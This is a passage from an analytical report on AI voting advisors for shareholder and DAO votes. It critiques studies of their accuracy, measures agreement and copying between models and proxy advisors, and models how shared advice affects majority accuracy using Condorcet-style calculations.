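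The system also had little evidence about what happens when management loses. In the test years, about five in six failed proposals came from shareholders. If the training years were similar, the models that predict returns after a failure were trained mainly on shareholder proposals. Yet the system recommended voting against the director in 68% of close director elections, although only about 2% of those directors lost.

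Overall, it opposed 78% of proposals. Bakker and colleagues compare its advice with ISS's, Glass Lewis's and the actual results, but not with a rule of opposing every proposal, so it is hard to tell how much of the 1-point gap comes from distinguishing good proposals from bad ones.

Investors also do not know in advance which votes will be close, so the researchers trained another model to predict the level of support. Among the 999 proposals that it expected to end within 20 points of a majority, following the advice brought a gain of 0.4 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference was larger when the range was narrower.

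The comparison with ISS is less fair than it looks because the sample includes only close votes. Management proposals usually pass easily when ISS supports them, so ISS opposed most of the close ones. Shareholder proposals rarely come close without its support. In this sample, ISS backed 91% of shareholder proposals and only 20% of management proposals, and the results matched its advice 28% of the time. Bakker and colleagues suggest that shareholders may be better than proxy advisors at identifying what raises value, but the sample leaves out the many votes in which shareholders and ISS agreed by a wide margin.

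The study also relies on reconstructions of both proxy advisors' recommendations, like the one Iliev and Lowry used for ISS. This is probably a smaller problem, because their reconstruction was almost always accurate. But errors may be more common on contested items, which make up nearly all of the items in this study.

A three-day return is also a narrow measure of value. It reflects the part of the result that surprised investors, plus any other news from the meeting. A meeting with several close proposals still had only one price change. When the researchers dropped meetings where only some of the close results matched the advice, the average gap rose to about 1.2 points.

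In the year after the vote, companies whose vote results matched the advice also had faster growth in sales and profit margins. The researchers also tracked share prices for 180 trading days after the closest votes, using only those where the system predicted a large difference between passing and failing. The gap between companies whose results matched the advice and the rest reached 13 percentage points. Single votes, many of them advisory, are unlikely to explain a gap that large, so chance or other differences between the companies probably contributed.

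The advice also depended heavily on the choice of inputs. When Bakker and colleagues added Glass Lewis's recommendation to the data and retrained the system, its advice got clearly worse in the closer votes. They suggest that Glass Lewis's advice may have added noise. If one extra yes-or-no input can make the advice clearly worse, the original result may be partly due to a lucky choice of inputs.

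### Matching a DAO's decisions

The agent in *DAO-AI* starts from the web address of a proposal on Snapshot, the platform for voting off the blockchain. It collects the text, the votes so far, forum posts, similar past proposals and market data. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small language model, then picks an option and writes a justification. Its instructions are to choose whatever will maximize the organization's long-term growth, and to use the running vote count as only one piece of information.

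The agent's choices matched the DAO's final result in 92.5% of cases, compared with an average of 76.6% among people who had voted at least five times. Capponi and co-authors conclude that the agent could stand in for an average voter. However, they told it to pursue growth but scored it on agreement with the final result, so choosing a better option than the DAO did would have lowered its score.

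Most of the proposals were also easy to predict. The winning option received 94% of the voting power on average, and 99% in the median vote. Balietti and colleagues found that approving options took about 80% of the voting power across Snapshot, and they cite acceptance rates of 75% to 90% on earlier DAO platforms. A program that approved everything might score about as well as the agent, particularly in a sample this one-sided, but *DAO-AI* does not include that comparison. The agent matched 99.1% of results on two-way proposals that called for a change, where such a program would probably also do best, and 63.7% on those that did not.

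The agent could see the votes so far, but backing the leading option explains little of its score. It still matched 91.7% of results when the researchers withheld the votes and the discussion. It could predict most decisions from the proposal, its author's reputation and similar past cases, as one would expect if most proposals pass.

The agent matched only 54.2% of results on 156 contested proposals, where the winning option had at most 60% of the voting power. It matched 58.1% on the 118 of these with a simple for-or-against choice. Random guessing could do as well, since 118 coin tosses usually give between 41% and 59% heads. Contested votes made up less than 5% of the sample, so the agent's poor results on them barely affect its overall match rate of 92.5%.

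In the contested results, the option the researchers recorded as the winner had 37% of the voting power on average, while the agent's choice had 45%. This is also odd, because the winner of a for-or-against vote would normally have more than half. Some proposals may have failed for lack of a quorum despite having more support, or the data may contain errors. In either case, 54.2% could understate how well the agent predicted what voters wanted.

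Capponi and co-authors also looked at token prices after the votes. In most groups of proposals, the price rose after 46% to 52% of the decisions the agent endorsed and after 46% to 48% of those the DAOs made. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent's choices make economic sense. But the agent and the DAOs agreed more than nine times out of ten, so the two rates were bound to be similar. A useful test would focus on the roughly 250 proposals where they differed, though even then nobody could observe what would have happened if the DAO had taken the agent's advice.

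### Tests with newer models

By December 2026, OpenAI had long since replaced gpt-4o-mini, and Llama 3.3 was two years old. A current model could look up Abbott's share price and salary figures, and it would probably reason better about a contested DAO proposal. The weak scores above are therefore poor evidence of what AI voting advisors can do now. They are more useful for judging the tests, because a stronger model would face the same problems with base rates and past results.

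There appears to be little published testing of 2026 models on shareholder votes. The closest to such a test is *AI as the New Proxy Advisor* (2026), for which the communications firm Kekst CNC asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity about contested board elections from 2023 to 2025. According to an extract on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, activist investors won at least one seat in 41% of these contests. Each chatbot favored at least a partial victory for the activists well over half the time, and Gemini did so in 77% of cases.

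This suggests a tendency to side with activists but does not show that the chatbots were wrong, because the activists who lost may have deserved to win. Ervine (2026) points out that the chatbots had no voting policy to apply, so their answers are a better guide to what a retail shareholder would hear than to how an institution's own system would vote. She adds that a chatbot sometimes gave different answers to the same question, whereas Lee and Souther set up their model to prevent this.

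### What good advice would mean

A system that applies a written policy gives good advice when it follows that policy, even if ISS or most shareholders disagree. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can formally check a rule-based program against its specification but cannot yet do this for a large language model. A fund would instead have to test the system on a sample of proposals. Several people who know the policy could decide the same proposals without seeing the system's answers. The fund could then measure the system's error rate on the proposals where those people agree, and their disagreements would show where the policy is unclear. The sample should include plenty of exceptions to the policy's usual rules, because otherwise a system that ignores exceptions will look accurate.

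A system meant to raise a company's value should publish its advice before the vote and cover every item on the ballot, including those nobody expects to be close. Its results should then beat simple rules such as always supporting or always opposing the board. Even a system that passed this test would suit only investors who care about nothing but the company's value. Bakker and colleagues accept this, and describe their system as a way to measure how much value investors give up when they pursue other goals, not as a prescription for how to vote.

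Representing a DAO's token holders and improving its decisions are different aims. An agent that represents holders should agree with the people it votes for, including those in the minority, while one meant to improve decisions has to disagree with the majority sometimes, because always agreeing would leave the decisions unchanged.

In their proposal for AI shareholder representatives, Fulay and colleagues similarly separate how accurately a system reflects an investor's preferences from whether she has thought those preferences through. They suggest testing accuracy by collecting investors' own votes on existing proposals and checking whether the system predicts those votes. There is no record of how investors would have voted after studying a proposal. The closest substitute might be to pay a sample of investors to study a few proposals before voting, then check whether the system predicts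 their votes.

Past vote results are a poor standard for judging an AI advisor's recommendations unless its aim is to predict what voters will do. Many past voters had not studied the proposal and were following ISS, the board or the proposal's author, so an advisor that agrees with them may be copying their deference. Agreement with results will also become weaker evidence of good advice as more people use AI voting advisors. Once enough voters follow the same advisor, their votes will decide the results, which will then match its advice even when the advice is bad.

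## How far AI advisors agree with one another

Suppose ten asset managers each use an AI voting advisor, and all ten vote against the same director. They may all have used the same model. They may have used different models that independently produced the same recommendation. Or the models may all have repeated ISS's recommendation to oppose the director.

These explanations call for different remedies. If one model gives everyone the same answer, some managers can switch to another. Switching helps little if different models tend to agree, and not at all if the new model also copies ISS.

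### Measuring repetition, agreement and copying

Agreement between one model's repeated answers is the easiest kind to measure. A researcher asks the model the same question several times and counts how often two of its answers match. The researcher should also vary the wording, because two managers are unlikely to write the same prompt.

Showing that a model copies ISS requires an experiment in which researchers remove or reverse ISS's recommendation in the material the model reads, then check whether the model's own recommendation changes. Citing ISS isn't enough evidence of copying, because the model might have recommended the same vote without it. ISS's influence on investors was hard to measure for the same reason.

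Agreement between different models is easy to count but hard to interpret, because most proposals pass. Suppose two models each recommend voting for 90% of items but pick those items at random. They would still agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items.

A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, takes out this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

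Kappa is 0 if two advisors agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In the test by Lee and Souther, Llama 3.3 matched ISS on 75.0% of shareholder proposals when it had ISS's guidelines. But ISS and the model each favored about four in five proposals, so they would agree on 69.2% by chance, and kappa is only 0.19.

Even kappa can look high if both models flag the same obvious problems, such as a director who missed most of the board's meetings. About 95% of ballot items are routine. Two models that agreed on all of those and voted at random on the rest would agree about 97.5% of the time, so a useful comparison has to report contested items separately.

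Correlated errors are harder still to measure in voting. On a multiple-choice test, researchers can check whether two models that are both wrong picked the same wrong answer. On a for-or-against vote they must have, since there is only one wrong answer. What matters instead is how often the models are wrong together. If each is wrong on 20% of items and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 4%. If both are wrong on 12%, the correlation between their errors is

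(0.12 − 0.04) ÷ (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.5.

This calculation needs a correct answer for each item, and most contested votes don't have one that everyone accepts. Measuring how often AI advisors agree about governance is therefore much easier than measuring how often they make the same mistakes.

### Four chatbots on 49 proxy fights

Kekst CNC ran the most relevant test so far, using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. It covered 49 contests from 2023 to 2025. Most were probably board elections, but campaigns against a merger or other transaction were also eligible. On three days in winter 2026, the firm gave each chatbot the same prompt about each contest, telling it to act as an analyst advising investors before the vote and to recommend management, the activist or a split between them.

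The chatbots did not reliably repeat themselves. Within a single chatbot, the recommendation changed at least once in 38% of the contests. When one answer out of three differs, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so

0.38 × 2/3 = 25%.

If 38% is the rate for a typical chatbot, two shareholders who asked the same chatbot on different days would get different advice in about a quarter of these contests.

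The chatbots also differed from one another. The table shows the two furthest apart, along with the comparisons Kekst CNC used.

| | Backed the company | Split | Backed the activist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 23% | 42% | 35% |
| Perplexity | 41% | 7% | 52% |
| Four chatbots combined | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| ISS, proxy fights over three years | 56% | 8% | 36% |
| Glass Lewis, proxy fights over three years | 55% | 3% | 42% |
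| Actual results of the 49 contests | 59% | 27% | 14% |

Kekst CNC calls Perplexity the most company-friendly of the four chatbots. But Perplexity also fully backed activists more often than any other, because it rarely recommended a split. Which chatbot looks friendliest to activists therefore depends on whether a split counts as a win for them.

Kekst CNC published each chatbot's totals but not how often two chatbots agreed on the same contest. Based on these totals, Gemini and Perplexity could have agreed on at most 23% + 7% + 35% = 65% of their answers. They therefore disagreed at least 35% of the time, more than the quarter or so that a single chatbot's own inconsistency would produce. The most similar pair of chatbots could have agreed on up to 95% of their answers, but may have agreed much less often.

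The combined figure of 37% is also puzzling, because the four chatbots' separate rates of support for companies average 33%. Kekst CNC does not explain how it combined the rates.

ISS's 56% is only loosely comparable with the chatbots' 37%, because it covers proxy fights in general over three years, not only the 49 in the test. According to Kekst CNC's chart, the two proxy advisors supported companies 50% and 31% of the time in the test contests on which they issued recommendations. The chatbots' 37% falls between those figures. The chatbots favored activists more often than the voters did, but it is not clear that they supported management less often than both proxy advisors in these contests.

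The chatbots' answers show signs of copying. Well over half mentioned ISS's or Glass Lewis's position as a deciding factor. Support from the proxy advisors was the most common reason given for backing a company (71% of those recommendations) and the second most common for backing an activist (58%). Claude cited it in nearly every recommendation for a company. Press releases, including copies on automated websites, made up nearly a third of the sources the chatbots cited, company websites another 20%, and leading business media only 6%.

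But the reasons a chatbot lists may not be what produced its answer. If ISS and a chatbot both opposed a board after years of poor returns, the chatbot could cite ISS even if it would have reached the same conclusion without it. Kekst CNC did not remove ISS's recommendations and ask again to test this.

Kekst CNC asked the chatbots about the contests after all of them were over. The prompt told the chatbots to use only information from before the vote, but some answers cited the actual result as confirming the recommendation. If a shareholder asked before a vote, less material would be online, and ISS might not have issued a recommendation yet. Kekst CNC sells communications advice to companies in proxy fights, and its research partner, Five Blocks, sells a service that monitors what AI models write about clients. Both benefit if companies worry about how chatbots will treat them, although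 this doesn't make the percentages wrong.

If the chatbots are copying the proxy advisors, they could extend the advisors' reach to retail investors. A chatbot that repeats ISS's advice would give it to these investors for free, possibly without making clear how much of the answer came from ISS.

### Two models with the same voting policy

Kekst CNC concludes that AI "is not monolithic", but it tested chatbots that had no voting policy to follow. The founder of Pennant AI, quoted in *Proxy Voting* (Ervine, 2026), argues that such a test uses the wrong measure. He thinks a system should be judged on whether it can reflect a particular investor's policy, and that one set up for a long-term index investor might vote differently from one set up for a fund that trades on corporate events.

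Lee and Souther's results give a rough idea of how much a policy matters. Without ISS's guidelines, Llama favored 87% of the shareholder proposals and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next only 8%, so the two models must have disagreed on at least 79% of them. With the guidelines, Llama favored 82% and Qwen3-Next about 66%, so they disagreed on somewhere between about 15% and 52% of proposals. Even the top of that range is well below the 79% minimum without the guidelines.

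The two models started far apart, and a shared policy brought them much closer together. If this holds for newer models, two asset managers that give different models the same ready-made policy may vote much more alike than one would expect from their using different models. Testing chatbots without a policy may also overstate how much institutions' systems differ.

The wording of the instructions mattered less in this study. When Lee and Souther told Llama to act as a fund manager instead of a proxy advisor's analyst, its agreement with ISS fell only from 75.0% to 72.2%. Stricter instructions to follow the guideline raised it to 76.4%. The share of proposals on which Llama changed its answer may be larger than these differences, because changes toward ISS and away from it cancel out.

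Models from a single developer can also disagree. *QOC DAO* (2025) tested three OpenAI models on 102 past proposals from PowerDAO, using the same decision method for each. The smallest and oldest, which the paper calls GPT-4-mini, matched the DAO's decision on 66.7% of proposals, GPT-5-mini on 54.9% and GPT-5 on 51.9%. GPT-4-mini matched the DAO on 15 more proposals than GPT-5 did, so the two models must have disagreed on at least 15. The stronger models more often rejected proposals that the DAO had accepted. An update to a shared model could therefore shift the votes of everyone who uses it in the same direction at once.

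Even a single model can produce varied votes if it has different descriptions of its users, as Event Horizon's agents did on Arbitrum. When they voted on council pay, two ballots picked at random would have matched less than half the time, though the question was more about preference than fact.

### Shared mistakes on questions with known answers

Studies outside governance can examine shared mistakes because their questions have an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of test results. In one, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

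Choosing models from different developers did little to reduce agreement on wrong answers. Among the 71 models, sharing a developer raised that agreement by only about 2 percentage points, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy made a much larger difference. The researchers estimate that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. An investor who replaces a weak model with a strong one can therefore expect fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones will more often match other investors' mistakes.

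Part of this pattern may come from the tests. Strong models get the easy questions right, so they fail mainly on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer. If the answer key contains an error, strong models that give the correct answer will all be marked wrong.

Kim and colleagues also tested 20 models on a task that depends more on judgment and is closer to voting: rating how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions. The models' errors, measured against human ratings, had a correlation of about 0.65. Any mistakes in the human ratings would inflate this correlation, because they would make all the models appear wrong in the same direction. In a simulation with 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each employer had instead picked its interviewees independently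 at random, the figure would be 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Much of that gap is expected, since a poorly qualified applicant should be rejected everywhere.

Models still share mistakes in more recent work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. Yet a majority vote among all 15 was right only 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

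Shared mistakes are only part of the reason for that gap. The majority also includes weak models, and nobody knows which model is best until after the test. The gap is still bad news for designs such as Cybergov on Polkadot, which combines three models in the hope that they will correct one another. Legal questions resemble one part of an AI voting advisor's work, such as deciding whether a company's bylaws already provide what a shareholder proposal requests, but they are much less like deciding whether a chief executive deserves a bonus.

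*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts, with 50 responses per model to each prompt. The study converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest score. For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

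These scores look high mainly because the comparison was weak. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for responses to unrelated prompts, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that they already had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The original study's pairs were still two to three times as likely as these pairs to score above 0.8, so part of its finding holds. People have also compared time to a river for thousands of years, but neither study measured how similar people's answers would be.

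A similarity score of this kind would be a poor guide to votes. Two analyses of the same pay package would share many words and figures, so they could score as very similar even if one recommended voting for it and the other against. To find out whether AI advisors vote alike, a researcher should compare their votes. The written reasons are useful for finding out whether the advisors relied on the same facts.

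Schaeffer and colleagues also found that responses became more varied when they reworded the prompt, for example by asking the model to think of what most models would write and then do something else. That may be useful for poetry, but it would be a bad way to make voting advisors independent, because an advisor that avoids the usual answer will often avoid the right one.

### Copying a false rating

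The best experimental evidence of copying comes from stock ratings. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, gave language models 8,868 analyst reports on companies and asked for the models' own ratings of bullish, neutral or bearish. The reports averaged about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), and each gave the analyst's rating in its first sentence. The study used three versions of each report: the original, one without that sentence, and one with a false rating in that sentence.

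OpenAI's GPT-5.1 matched the analyst's rating on 87.4% of the reports when it couldn't see the rating and on 94.6% when it could. The 87.4% is not impressive, since analysts rated 72% of the stocks bullish. When the reports included a sentence stating a false rating, GPT-5.1 chose that rating in 33.5% of cases. Without the sentence, it could have chosen that rating in at most 12.6% of cases, because it matched the analyst's real rating in all the others. The false sentence therefore changed its answer on at least a fifth of the reports, even though the rest of the text still supported the analyst's real view.

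The models varied widely in how often they followed the false rating. A small Google model did so in 11% of cases, probably no more often than it would have without the sentence, while a Mistral model did so in 60%. Size did not predict which models would follow the rating. Hu and Zhao report an average of about 30%, but their figures for the individual models average 38%.

Seeing the same real rating also made the models agree with one another more. GPT-5.1 and the Mistral model must have agreed on at least 66% of reports without the rating and at least 91% with it, given how often each matched the analyst. The ratings did not generally make the models more accurate. With the ratings, nearly all the models predicted later stock performance correctly about 33% of the time, the same as the analysts and about as often as guessing among three options. Without the ratings, some models did slightly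 better than the analysts and others clearly worse.

An AI voting advisor that reads ISS's recommendation before giving its own could well behave in the same way. It might copy even more, because ISS has a strong reputation, or less, if it is prompted to apply the client's policy. Hu and Zhao did not test voting, but a manager could easily adapt their method by giving its system the same past proposals with ISS's real recommendation, with no recommendation and with the opposite one, then counting how often its advice changes. The test would be especially useful for a manager that bought the system to rely less on ISS.

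### A parallel from political elections

Research on election advice shows how one model can lean the same way when advising people with different views. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the preferences of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election. The data covered their views on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and how much each issue mattered to them. Gemini recommended a party to each voter. The researchers compared its recommendations with those of a published formula that picks the party closest to the voter's positions, giving more weight to the issues the voter cares about.

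Gemini agreed with the formula for 68% of the voters. But it recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of them, compared with about 19% under the formula. It recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% under the formula, and almost never recommended the BSW, a smaller party. When Gemini and the formula disagreed, they usually still picked parties from the same side of politics. For just over half of the voters, the party Gemini recommended was closer to their views on the three issues than the party they had chosen.

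So advice can help many individuals and still shift the total in one direction. The same could happen with AI representatives for fund investors. Each could reflect its own investor's preferences fairly well, while all of them slightly overstated the case for the same kind of proposal. No investor would notice, because the tilt appears only in the sum of thousands of recommendations.

The German study tested only Gemini, so it does not show that other models would favor the same parties. The researchers cite earlier work in which an older version of ChatGPT overestimated support for Die Linke, the opposite of Gemini's error. However, that work tested vote prediction, which is a different task from giving advice. The researchers also gave Gemini the voters in batches of 20, so its answer for one voter may have affected its answer for the next.

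### Which kinds are established for governance votes

Repetition is the only one of the three kinds of sameness with direct evidence from governance votes, and how much a model repeats itself depends on how it is set up. Lee and Souther's model always repeated itself because they had set it up to, while the consumer chatbots in Kekst CNC's test often changed their recommendations. Institutions are likely to want consistent answers, so their systems may repeat themselves more than the chatbots did.

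The idea that different models agree on contested votes is mostly inferred from law exams and other tests. In the few results on governance, models differ widely when they have no policy and less when they share one. These results do not show whether the models make the same mistakes. It is more likely that the chatbots copy proxy advisors, since they cite them so often and language models have been shown to copy stock ratings, but no one appears to have tested this on votes.

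A single study could examine all three. Researchers could pick a few hundred contested items before a proxy season and run several current models on each, repeatedly and under two or three voting policies. They could do this before ISS publishes its recommendations and again afterward. A control group of runs without access to the recommendations would separate ISS's effect from that of other news in between. The models' training data could not include the results, because the votes would not have happened yet. The study would cost little compared with what a large asset manager spends on stewardship.

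## What shared advice does to the result of a vote

Voters who follow the same AI advisor vote as a bloc, even if none of them knows about the others. The bloc determines the result more often when it is larger and when the other voters are more evenly split. Whether it makes the result better or worse depends on how accurate the advisor is and how well its followers would have voted without it.

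### When the followers decide

Let f be the advisor's following share and s the proposal's support among all other voters. The proposal's total support is f + (1 − f)s if the advisor backs it and (1 − f)s if the advisor opposes it. Under a simple majority rule, the recommendation changes the result whenever s lies between

(0.5 − f) ÷ (1 − f) and 0.5 ÷ (1 − f).

This interval is the decisive range. With a following share of 30%, it runs from 28.6% (0.2 ÷ 0.7) to 71.4% (0.5 ÷ 0.7). The other voters could favor a proposal by more than two to one and still lose if the advisor opposed it.

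| Following share | Decisive range | Width in points |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 46.8% to 53.2% | 6 |
| 10% | 44.4% to 55.6% | 11 |
| 25% | 33.3% to 66.7% | 33 |
| 30% | 28.6% to 71.4% | 43 |
| 40% | 16.7% to 83.3% | 67 |
| Over 50% | Any level | 100 |

Estimates of the share of votes that ISS sways range from 6% to 25%, a difference that matters more than it seems to. If ISS sways 6%, it decides only very close votes, but if it sways 25%, it decides any vote in which the larger side of the remaining votes is less than twice the size of the smaller.

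Outsiders see only the total vote. If 30% of votes follow an advisor that opposes a proposal, and total support is 42%, then 60% of the other votes were in favor. The advisor's support would have raised the total to 72%. In general, an advisor decided the result if it opposed a proposal that fell short of a majority by less than the share of votes that follow its advice.

A higher threshold moves the range upward. If a proposal needs two thirds of the votes cast, an advisor with a 30% share decides the result when support among the others is between 52% and 95%. The advisor then almost has a veto, but it can't pass a proposal that most other voters oppose.

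Abstention also matters because f is a share of votes cast. If followers hold a fraction h of all votes and always use them, and the other holders use a fraction t of theirs, then

f = h ÷ (h + t(1 − h)).

If an advisor's followers hold 10% of a DAO's tokens and everyone votes, the followers cast 10% of the votes. Their share rises to 27% if the other holders vote only 30% of their tokens, and to 53% if they vote only 10%. Because an automatic advisor votes every time, its influence grows as other holders vote less, even if it gains no new users.

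### Measuring the bloc's power

Game theorists use power indices to measure how often a voter or bloc can change a result. The Banzhaf index assumes that all the others vote by independent coin flips. Among 101 people with one vote each, any one of them breaks a tie about 8% of the time. If 30 of them follow one advisor, their bloc decides the result 99.97% of the time, because the other 71 almost always split closely enough for 30 votes to settle it. Each of those 71 people still has one vote but now decides the result only about once in 7,300 votes.

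A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the probability that the voter turns a coalition into a majority when voters join it one by one in random order. The bloc of 30 does so in 30 of its 72 possible positions, or 42% of the time. In a large electorate, the bloc's index is the width of the decisive range, f ÷ (1 − f), because random ordering makes every level of support among the others equally likely.

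The two figures are far apart because they use different assumptions about the other voters, and neither assumption is realistic. Most corporate and DAO proposals pass by margins too wide for an advisor with a modest following to change the result. A better measure would take an estimate of the share of votes that follow the advisor and count how many past proposals were close enough for that share to decide the result. That count would be small for routine items and much larger for contested mergers or close pay votes.

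### How 30 followers change a majority of 101

An advisor that decides the result of a vote does no harm if it is right more often than the voters would have been. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave the standard argument for trusting the voters. His jury theorem assumes that a vote has one right answer and that each voter has the same chance, above 50%, of choosing it, independently of the others. A majority is then right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

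Shared advice violates the assumption that votes are independent. The table shows how often a majority of 101 voters is right when unaided voters are right 60% or 51% of the time and every advisor is right 75% of the time.

| | Unaided voters right 60% | Unaided voters right 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows an advisor | 98% | 58% |
| 30 follow one advisor | 76% | 75% |
| 30 split evenly among three independent advisors | 94% | 83% |

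In the first column, 101 unaided voters cast about 61 right votes and 40 wrong ones on average. Luck typically moves this lead of 20 by about ten votes in either direction, so it rarely disappears. Once 30 people follow the advisor, the other 71 produce an average lead of only 14. A mistake by the advisor puts 30 votes on the wrong side, and the majority is then right only about 3% of the time:

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.03 ≈ 0.76.

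Each follower has become more accurate, and so has the average vote, but the majority's accuracy has fallen by 22 percentage points. A single advisor would have to be right about 98% of the time to avoid lowering the majority's accuracy in this case.

If one of three independent advisors is wrong and the other two are right, ten votes go to the wrong side and 20 go to the right side. All three are wrong at once less than 2% of the time. Having three advisors helps less if they make the same mistakes. If all three give one common answer half the time and answer independently otherwise, their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the majority is right about 85% of the time.

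When unaided voters are right only 51% of the time, the other 71 have an average lead of 1.4 votes, and chance moves that lead by about eight votes. Their votes nearly cancel out, so the advisor decides the result and is right 75% of the time, whereas the unaided vote was close to a coin toss. In both columns the majority ends up about as accurate as the single advisor, so voters lose a lot of accuracy if their unaided majority was usually right and gain a lot if it was not.

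### How many votes good advice deserves

Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, uses a known result about the best voting weights for independent voters. A voter who is right with probability p should have a weight proportional to

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

This gives 1.10 for an advisor that is right 75% of the time and 0.41 for a voter who is right 60% of the time, so the advisor should count about as much as 2.7 of these voters. If 30 voters follow it, it has about 11 times the weight it should. If unaided voters are right only 51% of the time, the advisor should count as much as 27 of them, and 30 followers is close to the ideal number.

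The harm therefore grows as more people follow the advisor. If voters deciding on their own are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time when three people follow the advisor, 95% when ten do, and 83% when 20 do. The vote gets worse even if nobody becomes less careful, and no single follower makes much difference.

So far, the followers have been as capable as everyone else, but the people most likely to follow an advisor are those who know least. Suppose the 30 followers would be right only 51% of the time on their own, while the other 71 voters are right 60% of the time. The majority is then right about 93% of the time if all 101 use their own judgment, 96% if the 30 abstain, and 76% if the 30 follow the advisor. Abstaining gives the best result of the three, even though following the advisor makes each of the 30 far more accurate.

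Strnad explains that abstaining can work so well because it has the same effect as giving one's votes to everyone else in proportion to the votes they cast, which leaves the decision to many sources instead of one. This weakens the case for AI voting advisors as a cure for low turnout, at least where a reasonably informed and independent group already votes. If the other 71 voters were also each right only 51% of the time, the majority would be right 57% of the time with abstention and 75% with the advisor.

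### How many independent voters a correlated group is worth

Most real voters are influenced by a source without copying it completely. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews what theorists have proved about these intermediate cases. Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority can still be right more often than its average member when votes are correlated, provided average accuracy is high enough for the amount of correlation. The majority's advantage generally shrinks as positive correlation grows. Negative correlation can help, because one voter's mistake then tends to coincide with another's right answer.

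A common way to express the loss is the effective number of voters, the number of independent voters whose combined judgment would be as reliable. If n voters are each right with probability p and the correlation between any two votes is r, the share of right votes has variance

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n.

For m independent voters, the variance is p(1 − p) ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives

effective number of voters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

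At a correlation of r = 0.1, 100 voters count as about nine independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that even a thousand count as only about ten, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives an approximation for calculating the majority's accuracy from this number. If the 100 voters are each right 60% of the time, this correlation lowers the majority's accuracy from about 98% to 73%.

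In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models tested on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so they counted as 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

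But average correlation can be misleading, because votes with the same pairwise correlations can still combine in different ways. In the 101-voter example with 30 followers, the average correlation between votes is about 0.09, which gives an effective number of 10.5 under the formula. The approximation then predicts that the majority is right 84% of the time, but the true figure is 76%. The average over all pairs of voters doesn't show that all the dependence is within one bloc large enough to decide the vote.

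The formula can also be too pessimistic. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) considers voters who each follow an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise use their own judgment. If the leader is as accurate as the voters, the correlation between two votes is π². Suppose π is 15% and the leader and voters are each right 60% of the time. The majority's accuracy then approaches 100% as the number of voters grows, because even when the leader is wrong, 85% of people vote independently and 60% of those are right, which makes 51% of the total. The formula, however, limits the effective number of voters to 44, which suggests that the majority would be right only about 91% of the time, however many people voted.

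A large group of otherwise independent voters can therefore outvote a mistaken advisor if

(1 − f) × p > 0.5.

If voters are right 60% of the time on their own, the share who follow the advisor has to stay below one sixth, the same limit as in the theorem that Karge uses. The limit is 2% for voters who are right 51% of the time and one third for those who are right 75% of the time. Above the limit, adding more voters doesn't help, and the majority becomes no more reliable than the advisor. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) similarly conclude that, under common influences in general, large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups".

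Someone who consults several AI advisors can use disagreement as a rough test of their independence. Three independent advisors that are each right 75% of the time all agree on only 44% of questions, and when they do, they are right 96% of the time. If a panel's advisors agree on nearly everything, they are probably sharing mistakes or facing unusually easy questions. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, show that disagreement is normal even in an excellent panel. With 20 independent advisors that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisors dissent from it about 61% of the time. A fund that switched to a more unanimous set of advisors might lose the independence that made its panel reliable.

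### Why everyone might adopt the same algorithm anyway

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

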